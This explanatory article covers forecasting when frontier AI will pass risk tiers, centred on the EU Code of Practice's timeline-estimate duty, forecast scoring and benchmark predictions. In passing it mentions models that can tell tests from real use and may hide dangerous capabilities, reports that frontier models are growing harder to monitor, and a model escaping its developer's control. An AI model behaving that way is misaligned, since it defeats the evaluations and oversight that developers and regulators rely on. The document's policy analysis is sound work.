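# Forecasting when systemic risks from frontier AI will arise

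## What a forecast of a risk's arrival says

Forecasts of systemic risk from frontier AI estimate when the most capable AI models will become able to cause large-scale harm, and when such harm will become likely in practice. AI developers, governments, academics and professional forecasters make these forecasts, mostly to help decide when to start preparing. A safeguard can take months or years to build (its lead time), so a developer or government that starts only once the danger is present will be late by that lead time. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. How long a government can safely wait depends on when the danger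 will arrive.

### Frontier models, systemic risks and risk tiers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, can competently do a wide range of tasks, whereas a narrower system might only read X-rays.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives "systemic risk" a legal meaning. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's definitions. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the firms that build products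 on the model to the people who use them. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Under this definition, each new leading model raises the standard for "high-impact", so a model can drop out of the class without changing. The Act therefore also sets a fixed threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer).

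Developers can look to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which appeared in July 2025, for a detailed way of meeting their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, though *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a developer who follows it gains a legal presumption of compliance. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by lowering the skill an attacker needs.
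- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Signatories must also search for systemic risks beyond the four listed, and the Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. Even so, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds the four much narrower than the Act's definition of systemic risk and says they include almost nothing about fundamental rights.

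For each of the four risks, a signatory must define risk tiers, which are levels of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, at which stated safeguards become necessary. Developers usually call these levels capability thresholds, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had them in their safety policies before the Code existed. Under the Code, tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must lie above the model's present level, so the developer always has to estimate when the next tier will be reached. For other risks, a signatory may use a different test of acceptability where tiers are unsuitable. A risk without a tier has no obvious date to forecast, which makes the more diffuse harms harder to forecast.

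### Three dates

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the steps from a capability to a catastrophe as a causal chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event has wider effects. Their example is a criminal who uses a new model to write convincing fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The first harm occurs when an email works and the criminal gets into the company's files. The wider effects come later, if a hostile state buys the files and copies a weapon.

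Society can interrupt the chain of events leading to harm at each step. For example, the manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, train employees to spot such emails, or plant false documents among the real ones. These measures change whether and when the harm occurs without changing what the model can do.

A forecast of a risk's arrival may refer to any of three dates. The date of crossing is when a developer first has a model that passes a risk tier. The date of wide access is when people can use the capability without the developer's safeguards. The date of harm is when the capability causes large-scale harm or measurably raises the chance of it.

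Voice cloning shows that these dates can be years apart, though the harm is smaller than those the Act has in view. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia and Zhang, 2018), a Google paper from June 2018, described a system that could speak in a stranger's voice after processing only seconds of it, so the crossing came no later than mid-2018. Four and a half years later, on 23 January 2023, the start-up ElevenLabs released a test version of its easy-to-use public voice generator (Futurism, *Series of Un4Chanate Events*). Within days, people were misusing it. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) describes cloned celebrity voices reading out slurs. Large financial losses took longer to appear in official figures. The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately for 2025, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled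 scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as $893 million across 22,364 complaints.

Even that last date is open to dispute. The FBI's total covers every kind of AI fraud, and according to PPC Land, just over $5 million of it came from "distress scams", in which scammers use cloned voices to pose as relatives begging for money. Whether voice cloning has already caused large harm depends on how much harm counts as large.

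Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are predicting the dates of different events. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar division into capability, deployment and effects on society. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

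The length of these gaps is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after launch. Falling costs help close the gap between crossing and wide access. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models three actors with large, moderate and small budgets. As training becomes more efficient, the big spender reaches a given capability first, the moderate one reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the big spender has more advanced capabilities. Theft, leaks and the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can close the gap much faster.

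The dates also do not have to come in that order. A model that escapes its developer's control, or that a state uses in secret, could do damage before the public has access to anything comparable.

### What goes into an estimate

Development trajectories, the more familiar input because they are easy to chart, describe how fast AI itself is advancing. One such trajectory is the growth of computing power. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 each year, and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which improves as better methods and data let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Gains in the two multiply. If a developer uses five times as much computation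 as last year, and better methods have halved the amount needed for a given result, the effect is the same as a tenfold increase in computation.

Test scores track the outcome more directly. The top score on Epoch's capability index, a single scale for comparing models, has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At the same rate, the top score would reach 180 a year later. Projecting that score is easier than knowing whether a model that reached it would let a novice build a weapon.

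Release dates matter because capability becomes publicly available in jumps. Sarma and colleagues recount that four leading developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025. A smooth curve may cross a tier in March, but if no new model is released until June, outsiders will see the crossing in June, even though the developer may have had the model since April.

The other input is deployment context: who uses a model, how many they are, with what tools, permissions and oversight, and how well the world around it is defended. An appendix to the Code contains a long list of possible sources of systemic risk, and after the model's own capabilities and tendencies come a dozen or so factors of this sort. Among them are

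- the model's access to tools, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure;
- the degree of human oversight;
- the number of businesses and end users;
- how easily someone can strip out the model's safeguards or steal the model;
- the balance between offence and defence, including the number, capacity and motivation of potential attackers;
- the vulnerability of the environment that the model might affect.

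Some of these change as quickly as the models do. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. At that scale, a rare failure that a thousand testers would miss can happen daily.

The date of crossing depends almost entirely on development trajectories. The date of wide access also depends on release decisions, security and the price of computation, and the date of harm depends on nearly every input listed above. The forecasts that matter most to the public therefore depend on the inputs with the least data.

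Published thresholds do not always separate the two inputs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says developers often leave unclear whether a threshold refers to the model alone or to the model as used by particular people. A model that cannot help a beginner break into a hardened network may help an expert do so, and the two readings of the same threshold could give dates years apart.

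No formula converts a test score into a level of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats a direct conversion as infeasible and uses expert judgement to link the two. The experts look at what models at a given level can do, estimate how that changes each step of an attack, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. Each gives a best guess and an interval around it, and the researchers combine the answers. The procedure reduces overconfidence, but the resulting risk estimates still depend on the experts' opinions.

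### The forms an estimate takes

The simplest forecast of a risk's arrival is a range of dates, such as "between 2027 and 2030". A range is hard to use unless the forecaster also says how likely the risk is to arrive within it.

Percentiles show how a forecaster's probability is spread over possible dates. If a forecaster's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for a crossing are the ends of 2027, 2029 and 2036, the forecaster sees a 10% chance that it comes by the end of 2027, a 50% chance that it comes by the end of 2029, and a 10% chance that it comes after 2036 or never. The range is longer after the median than before it, as is often the case, because there is no limit to how late a crossing can come. Which percentile matters depends on the decision. If a safeguard takes two years to put in place and its absence would be disastrous, it is sensible to plan around 2027, even though the forecaster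 thinks the crossing probably won't have happened by then.

A forecaster can also fix a date and estimate the probability that a risk will arise by then. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

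Those figures are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that something else happens first. In this case, the assumption is that the world carries on as it is. The experts also made forecasts for a world that adopts pragmatic countermeasures, and still put the chance above 10% for five kinds of risk, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, because an official can learn little from a bare 20% chance of an event about whether any particular action would change it. But only one of the two worlds will exist, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

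### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome can almost never show that a probability forecast was wrong. If an event with a 20% forecast happens, that is consistent with the forecast, because one in five such events should happen. Judging forecasters therefore takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen.

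Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, however. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains only on odd days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated over time, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

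BS = (1/N) × Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

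Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. A forecast of 5% would have an expected score of about 0.18, and a forecast of 50% would have one of 0.25.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a score of 0.15 to 0.20 as typical of superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. AI systems now score similarly. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight of them on 287 questions about the economy, politics, health and other subjects, and the best scored about 0.17. Scores on different sets of questions are not strictly comparable, since some sets are harder. Some researchers also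 use another version of the formula, such as the one in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which runs from 0 to 2 and, for yes-or-no questions, gives twice the figures above.

For systemic risks the score has two weaknesses. First, it treats errors in both directions alike, so a 20% forecast for a catastrophe that happens gets the same penalty, 0.64, as an 80% forecast for one that does not, even though those mistakes are not equally bad. Second, it requires a track record, but there are few risk tiers, and each can be crossed for the first time only once. Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy in forecasting next quarter's inflation may not carry over to events without precedent, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that the standard forecasting tests do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

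### Why the threshold must be measurable

Forecasts can also be scored only if everyone can agree on what happened. Wang and colleagues give each of their questions a rule that names the source of the answer. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, and the Office for National Statistics settles it with its release of 13 August. A forecast for "Will the British economy do well?" could not be scored. It would also mean little, because two people who both answer 70% may be thinking of different events.

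The wording of a question alone can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasting platforms must define "artificial general intelligence" by checkable criteria before they can take predictions on it. Those criteria tend to be easier to meet, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier.

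Risk tiers have the same difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, gave one company 0% for the precision of its thresholds. The company had listed public tests that bear on dangerous knowledge and bias, but had not specified what score on any of them would be too high. Without such a score, nobody can check whether a forecast of when a model will cross the threshold was too early or too late.

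In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists, who broadly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold. They also agreed that this is difficult because tests of models have serious limits, there are no reliable ways to estimate risk, and companies have an interest in staying below the threshold. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure and forecast, but the same experts considered it too poor a proxy for danger to be used alone. Thresholds closer to actual harm matter more but are harder to measure.

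Even when a tier is well defined, it may be unclear when a model reached it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had found only that the models might have reached the tier, so a forecast that this would happen in 2025 could not be scored as right or wrong. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so developers may miss a dangerous capability before release. If a developer then recorded the crossing months after it happened, a correct forecast would be scored as wrong.

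## The EU Code of Practice: developers must estimate when risk tiers will be passed

A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has to estimate when its models will pass the next risk tier. It includes the estimate in its Safety and Security Framework, the document describing how it assesses and limits systemic risks. It then sends the Framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since the rule covers any model the developer will "have", it includes models that only the company's own staff can use.

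The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The safety chapter, which requires the timeline estimates, applies only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. A company that offers such a model in the EU without signing must still assess and reduce its risks, but it can show this in other ways, and the Code's duty to estimate a timeline does not apply to it.

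### How the rule changed between drafts

Independent experts wrote the Code in consultation with about 1,000 stakeholders. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft already had a sub-measure on forecasting risks, which called for "best effort" estimates.

Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) made the duty much more specific. Measure 4.4 would have required each developer to estimate when it expected to reach each risk tier it had not yet reached, and to say how uncertain it was. The estimates could be ranges or probability distributions. The developer would also have named milestones, meaning changes in measurable indicators that it expected to see before a model reached the tier. A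 performance indicator for the measure was the percentage of unreached tiers that had an estimate, with a target of 100%.

That target would have measured whether an estimate existed, regardless of its quality, so a developer could have scored 100% by writing "between one and twenty years" beside every tier. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, dropped the performance indicators, and the chairs warned readers not to expect them in the final version. They had tightened the reporting commitments instead.

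In its final version, from July 2025, Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues requires an estimate for each systemic risk that has tiers. The developer must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can still be a range or a probability distribution. The developer must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

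The biggest loss from the second draft is the requirement to estimate dates for tiers beyond the next one. Suppose a developer has four tiers for cyber offence, A to D, and its best model has reached A. Under the second draft, it would have had to give dates for B, C and D. Under the final text, it only has to estimate when it will get past A. If the safeguards for D take three years to build, the developer may need to start on them before it reaches B, but it no longer has to make the estimate for D that would show this. It also doesn't have to define C and D, because the final text requires only one unreached tier per risk.

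The final text also dropped the milestones, which would have given a way to find out early that an estimate is wrong. It left out the second draft's aim that developers should, where possible, define their tiers on a fixed scale that allows comparison between companies. Without a common scale, two companies' dates may not be comparable.

However, the final text requires developers to justify their estimates, whereas the second draft asked them to state their uncertainty but not to defend the estimate. The AI Office can examine a justification long before the estimated date. For example, an official can ask why a developer expects slower progress next year than last year, and can recognize a poor answer before the risk tier is passed. The final text also expressly lets developers use surveys and combined forecasts that they produce with other companies. For a regulator, the required reasons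 are worth more than the 100% target that was dropped, though probably not more than the dropped milestones, which would have tested those reasons against events.

### What feeds the estimate and what depends on it

Under the precautionary principle in Recital (g) of the Code's preamble, developers should not ignore a risk because science does not yet allow a complete assessment of it. When they identify systemic risks, they should also take into account the "extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories". So if use of a model is doubling every few months, its developer should not dismiss a risk merely because few people use the model today.

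However, the recital applies to the list of risks, not directly to the estimates of when risk tiers will be passed. Tiers depend mainly on what a model can do, so fast adoption can add a risk to a developer's list without bringing its estimated date closer.

Under Measure 3.1, developers must gather information for each risk analysis that does not depend on their own model. Suggested methods include forecasting general trends, such as those in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use. Market analysis and expert interviews are also suggested, and developers can choose which methods to use.

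Under Measure 3.5, developers must use their best efforts after release to collect information relevant to their timeline estimates, for instance from user feedback, public leaderboards, software repositories and online forums. This matters because users often get more out of a model than its developer did in testing. If hobbyists connect a model to new tools and it starts to solve problems it had failed in testing, the developer may be closer to the next tier than it thought.

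The estimate should also change over time. Under Measure 1.3, a developer must keep its Framework up to date and review it at least once every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a model's capabilities are likely to change materially. In the review, the developer must consider how it expects to develop and release models, and how people will use them, over the next 12 months. It must date every revised version and log what changed and why. After a few years, the AI Office should have a series of dated estimates from each developer, which it could compare with what happened.

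Measure 4.2 links the estimate to the decision whether to go ahead with a model. A developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon be unacceptable, it must first act by adding safeguards, restricting the release or withholding the model, and then assess the risks again. The Code does not define "soon". Passing a tier does not automatically make a risk unacceptable, since the right safeguards may already be in place, but the measure covers cases where a developer expects to pass a tier soon and has no safeguards ready. Under Measure 6.1, a developer also considers the expected capabilities of its models when deciding which thieves and spies its defences must be able to stop.

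A developer must also file a Model Report with the AI Office for each model it puts on the market. Under Measure 7.3(4), the report must describe, in general terms, how the developer intends to develop the model further over the next six months, how future and more advanced models may differ from current ones, and what new safeguards it plans. The developer normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office can compare this description with the developer's timeline estimate. If the report describes a large jump in hacking ability expected by summer, but the Framework puts the next cyber tier three years away, the developer would need to explain the inconsistency.

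### A completed estimate

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a Framework template that developers can copy. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), has an entry for estimated timelines, with blanks for three percentiles, a justification, underlying assumptions and uncertainty factors.

The template also proposes tiers, such as a cyber offence tier for models that can carry out damaging attacks by themselves at no greater cost than human experts. METR counts a model as reaching this tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The length of task a model can complete at a given success rate is called its time horizon, so this tier is a time horizon of eight hours at 50%.

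The entry below is for an invented developer whose best model has a time horizon of 10 hours and has already passed that tier. The developer has set its next tier at 40 hours, a working week.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Systemic risk | Cyber offence |
| Highest tier already reached | Time horizon of 8 hours at 50% success |
| Next tier | Time horizon of 40 hours at 50% success |
| 10th percentile | Month 6 |
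| 50th percentile | Month 14 |
| 90th percentile | Month 30 |
| Justification | Going from 10 to 40 hours takes two doublings. The time horizon of our models has doubled about every 7 months, which gives 14 months. We see a 10% chance that it will double every 3 months or faster, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 15 months to double. |
| Underlying assumptions | Our spending on computation grows as planned. The next two large training runs start on time. Progress on our test tasks reflects progress on real attacks. |
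| Uncertainty factors | We have few test tasks longer than 20 hours. Better tools could raise the time horizon of a model we already have. Our estimate of the doubling time rests on four models. |

The time horizon must double log₂(40/10) = 2 times to reach the crossing. Doubling times of 3, 7 and 15 months therefore give crossings after 6, 14 and 30 months.

An entry like this can help a developer decide when to start work on a safeguard. Suppose the 40-hour tier requires better protection against theft of the model, and that the work takes 12 months. If the developer starts today, and the probability rises evenly between the percentiles, there is about a 40% chance that it will pass the tier before the work is done. If it waits six months, the work will end in month 18, and the chance rises to about 60%. Under METR's template, a developer would have this kind of protection in place before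 it builds a model that reaches the tier, because a thief can steal a model that is not yet on sale.

The same entry could have included a milestone from the median path, a time horizon of 20 hours in month 7. If a new model reached 20 hours in month 3, anyone who had read the milestone would know, with most of a year still to go, that the estimated date was probably too late. Without the milestone, the AI Office depends on the developer to notice this and revise the estimate.

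A much less useful entry might also comply, because the Code sets no limit on how wide a time range may be. A developer could write "We expect to exceed this tier in one to four years, depending on the pace of research" and add a paragraph of assumptions. Readers couldn't use that range to decide whether to start a 12-month security project now or in two years.

METR's template leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank. In an editorial note, METR quotes the Code's description of the risk and says that developers should define a measurable tier. They have to define one because manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code makes tiers compulsory. This is hard because, although a laboratory test can measure how far a model shifts people's opinions in a conversation, no agreed score marks the point where this becomes a systemic risk. A developer that picks an arbitrary score can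 forecast when it will reach that score, but the date will be a poor guide to when the danger arrives.

The template is also of limited help with biological weapons. METR presumes that a model has reached its example tier if it performs about as well on biology tests as three of the models that received precautionary safeguards in 2025. A developer whose model has already reached that tier needs a higher one to forecast. METR suggests a tier for models that could help experts match a leading state weapons programme, but does not work out how to measure it. The developers with the most advanced models therefore have to design the tier before they can estimate when a model will reach it.

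### Enforcement and publication

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Commission's main powers, which are to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures. For companies that have signed the Code, the Commission has said it will focus on whether they adhere to it. A signatory therefore risks enforcement if it leaves out its timeline estimate, but not merely because the estimate turns out wrong.

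The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August, but the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which a company's staff could use if they privately expect a model to pass a risk tier much sooner than the company's Framework suggests.

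In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are mainly about past events, but they could indirectly affect the estimates, since a company that changes its risk assessment after an incident may also have to revise its Framework.

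It is harder to check whether an estimate is sound than whether a developer has made one. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. Its signatories, who include three policy organisations and two members of the European Parliament, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. If the AI Office could run the invented developer's cyber tests itself, for example, it could confirm the starting point of 10 hours, but the pace of future progress would still be a matter of judgement.

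Martino Lena sees a deeper problem in the AI Office enforcing the rules against definitions that developers largely write for themselves and that are hard to compare. These definitions can greatly change timeline estimates. If the invented developer set its next tier at 160 hours instead of 40, its models would need four doublings instead of two, and the median date would move from month 14 to month 28, even though the models and the forecast of progress were the same. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy in which companies would disclose such choices but remain free to decide them. Readers could then at least see when a distant date came from a high tier.

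At present, the public may not see a developer's estimate of when it will pass a risk tier. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of its approval, but the developer has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The date when a company expects to have a much stronger model is plausibly a commercial secret, so a developer can publish its tiers without the dates. Independent forecasters then can't test the estimates or tell whether the full document contains a careful forecast or a single vague sentence.

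### Why a developer might prefer to be vague

Under Measure 4.2, a foreseeable risk may oblige a developer to delay or restrict a model. This gives the developer's estimates practical force, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep them vague. A company that has told the AI Office it has a 50% chance of passing a tier within four months will find it hard to argue later that it could not foresee the risk. A company that wrote "one to four years" has more room to argue. So a developer is better off giving a late or vague date than an early one, at least until something goes wrong.

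After an accident, regulators or claimants could use a precise estimate against the company. They could present an early date as proof that it knew what was coming, or a late date as proof that it had misjudged the danger. A cautious lawyer would therefore probably recommend a wide range with many qualifications.

The Code's drafting history suggests that this worry is realistic. The first draft required a developer's Model Report to match what the company used internally to make its decisions. The chairs removed this requirement after some respondents objected, and explained in the second draft that it might, for example, lead legal departments to insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The chairs were describing a possible effect of a different rule, but the same reasoning applies to forecasts. Employees may produce fewer internal estimates if every one might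 end up in front of a regulator.

The final Code contains two protections against this. Samwald and colleagues note in recital (d) that the AI Office must treat what developers send it as confidential under the Act, and that it will understand information about future developments as "subject to change". A company that gives a date in good faith and later revises it has therefore not broken a promise. This makes it safer for developers to give candid estimates, but equally safer to give careless ones, because no provision requires them to compare their old estimates with what happened. The closest requirement is that developers must build a safety margin into their decisions about acceptable risk and, in doing so, consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

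Confidentiality makes it safer for a company to tell the AI Office honestly that it expects to pass a risk tier soon, but it also shields the company from criticism by rivals, journalists and academics if its estimate is useless. The AI Office is the only outside reader that can count on seeing the full estimate. It can press for a better one by questioning the justification, comparing the estimate with the six-month outlook in the Model Report and asking for records of the company's key decisions. The public doesn't know whether developers have been vague, because the estimates are confidential. In principle, though, developers have an incentive to give wide ranges unless the Office routinely rejects them.

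### Pooled forecasts

At a meeting on 27 March 2026, the signatories discussed a possible remedy, which was to put a common set of questions to the companies twice a year and pool their answers anonymously. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, gave a briefing at the meeting. The companies had concerns about the idea, and the AI Office does not appear to have published a decision on it.

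The final Code already allows such a scheme, because developers may base their estimates on forecasts and surveys they produce with others. Every company would answer the same question, which would restore some of the comparability lost with the common scale for tiers. No company would have to give an alarming date under its own name. If some questions covered only the next six months, such as whether any model would reach a 20-hour time horizon by a certain day, it would soon be clear how accurate the group was.

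One difficulty with pooling estimates is that the average describes a typical company, while the date that matters most to the public is when the first company passes a tier. For example, five developers might each see a 20% chance of passing a tier within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough and would succeed or fail together, it is only 20%. The true figure is probably in between, but the average of the five answers is 20% in both cases. Whoever pools the estimates would therefore have to ask directly when the first developer will pass the tier.

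An average can also hide the most important estimate. Suppose the five companies' median estimates for when they will each pass a tier are 6, 12, 14, 18 and 24 months away. If the fastest company then has a breakthrough and cuts its estimate to 3 months, the middle estimate is still 14. Publishing all five would reveal the change, but people in the industry could probably guess which company had made it, because there are so few leading developers and those that know most about how soon a tier will be passed are the easiest to identify.

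Anonymity also weakens accountability, because nobody could ask a particular company to justify its survey answer or explain why it gave a much later date in its Framework. Pooled forecasts therefore can't replace the estimates that each developer must submit under its own name, and would be more useful as a benchmark for them. If the pooled forecast for a 40-hour time horizon were 14 months, and a leading developer estimated five years in its Framework, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

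A common forecast could also help with "marginal-risk" clauses, passages in some developers' Frameworks under which a company may consider pushing its models further because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which works on applying the Code consistently, discussed these clauses later in the year, at its fourth meeting on 17 July. The AI Office insisted that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A developer with such a clause has an interest in when its rivals will pass a tier, and so does the AI Office, since one company's crossing could loosen the limits on others. But the estimate in each developer's Framework covers only its own models.

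## Forecasting scores on tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers' estimates under the Code are confidential, but outside researchers and forecasters have published many predictions of test scores. Enough of these can now be compared with actual scores to judge their accuracy. The tests cover skills that bear on risk tiers, such as hacking and AI research, as well as mathematics and general knowledge. Some researchers fit a curve to past scores and extend it. Others ask a group of people for their best guesses and take the median.

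### Extending a curve

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used the first method to predict how AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, would score on three tests at the start of 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which contestants find and exploit flaws in programs. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in AI research, such as fine-tuning a small language model. On its scale, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts.

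Scores on a test usually follow an S-curve over time. They stay near zero while the test is too hard, climb steeply, and flatten out near the maximum, so a straight line through past scores soon goes wrong. The researchers therefore worked in two steps. They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to a rating of its general ability, using only models that were the best available when they came out. They then fitted an S-curve from the rating to the test score, using all the models they had:

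rating = a × (release date) + b

score = σ(c × rating + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the researchers estimated a, b, c and d from the data. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer. It works like a chess rating and has no maximum. Nearly every public model has a rating, but few have scores on any particular test. The researchers use release date as a proxy for growing computation and better methods, because most leading developers no longer disclose how much computation they use.

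To check the method, Pimpale and colleagues applied it to 38 older models and six question-answering tests. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. Using a rating based on performance across many tests reduced the error to 8.2 points, but some of the test scores it required were missing for the newest models. Some of these forecasts were for only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over a year.

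The researchers made two forecasts for most tests because a score depends heavily on the software around the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one.

### Asking people

Around the same time, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so this group was more likely than most to overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results, and the table compares them with the forecasts from the curve.

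| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Curve, simple set-up | Curve, best set-up | Survey median | Actual score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |
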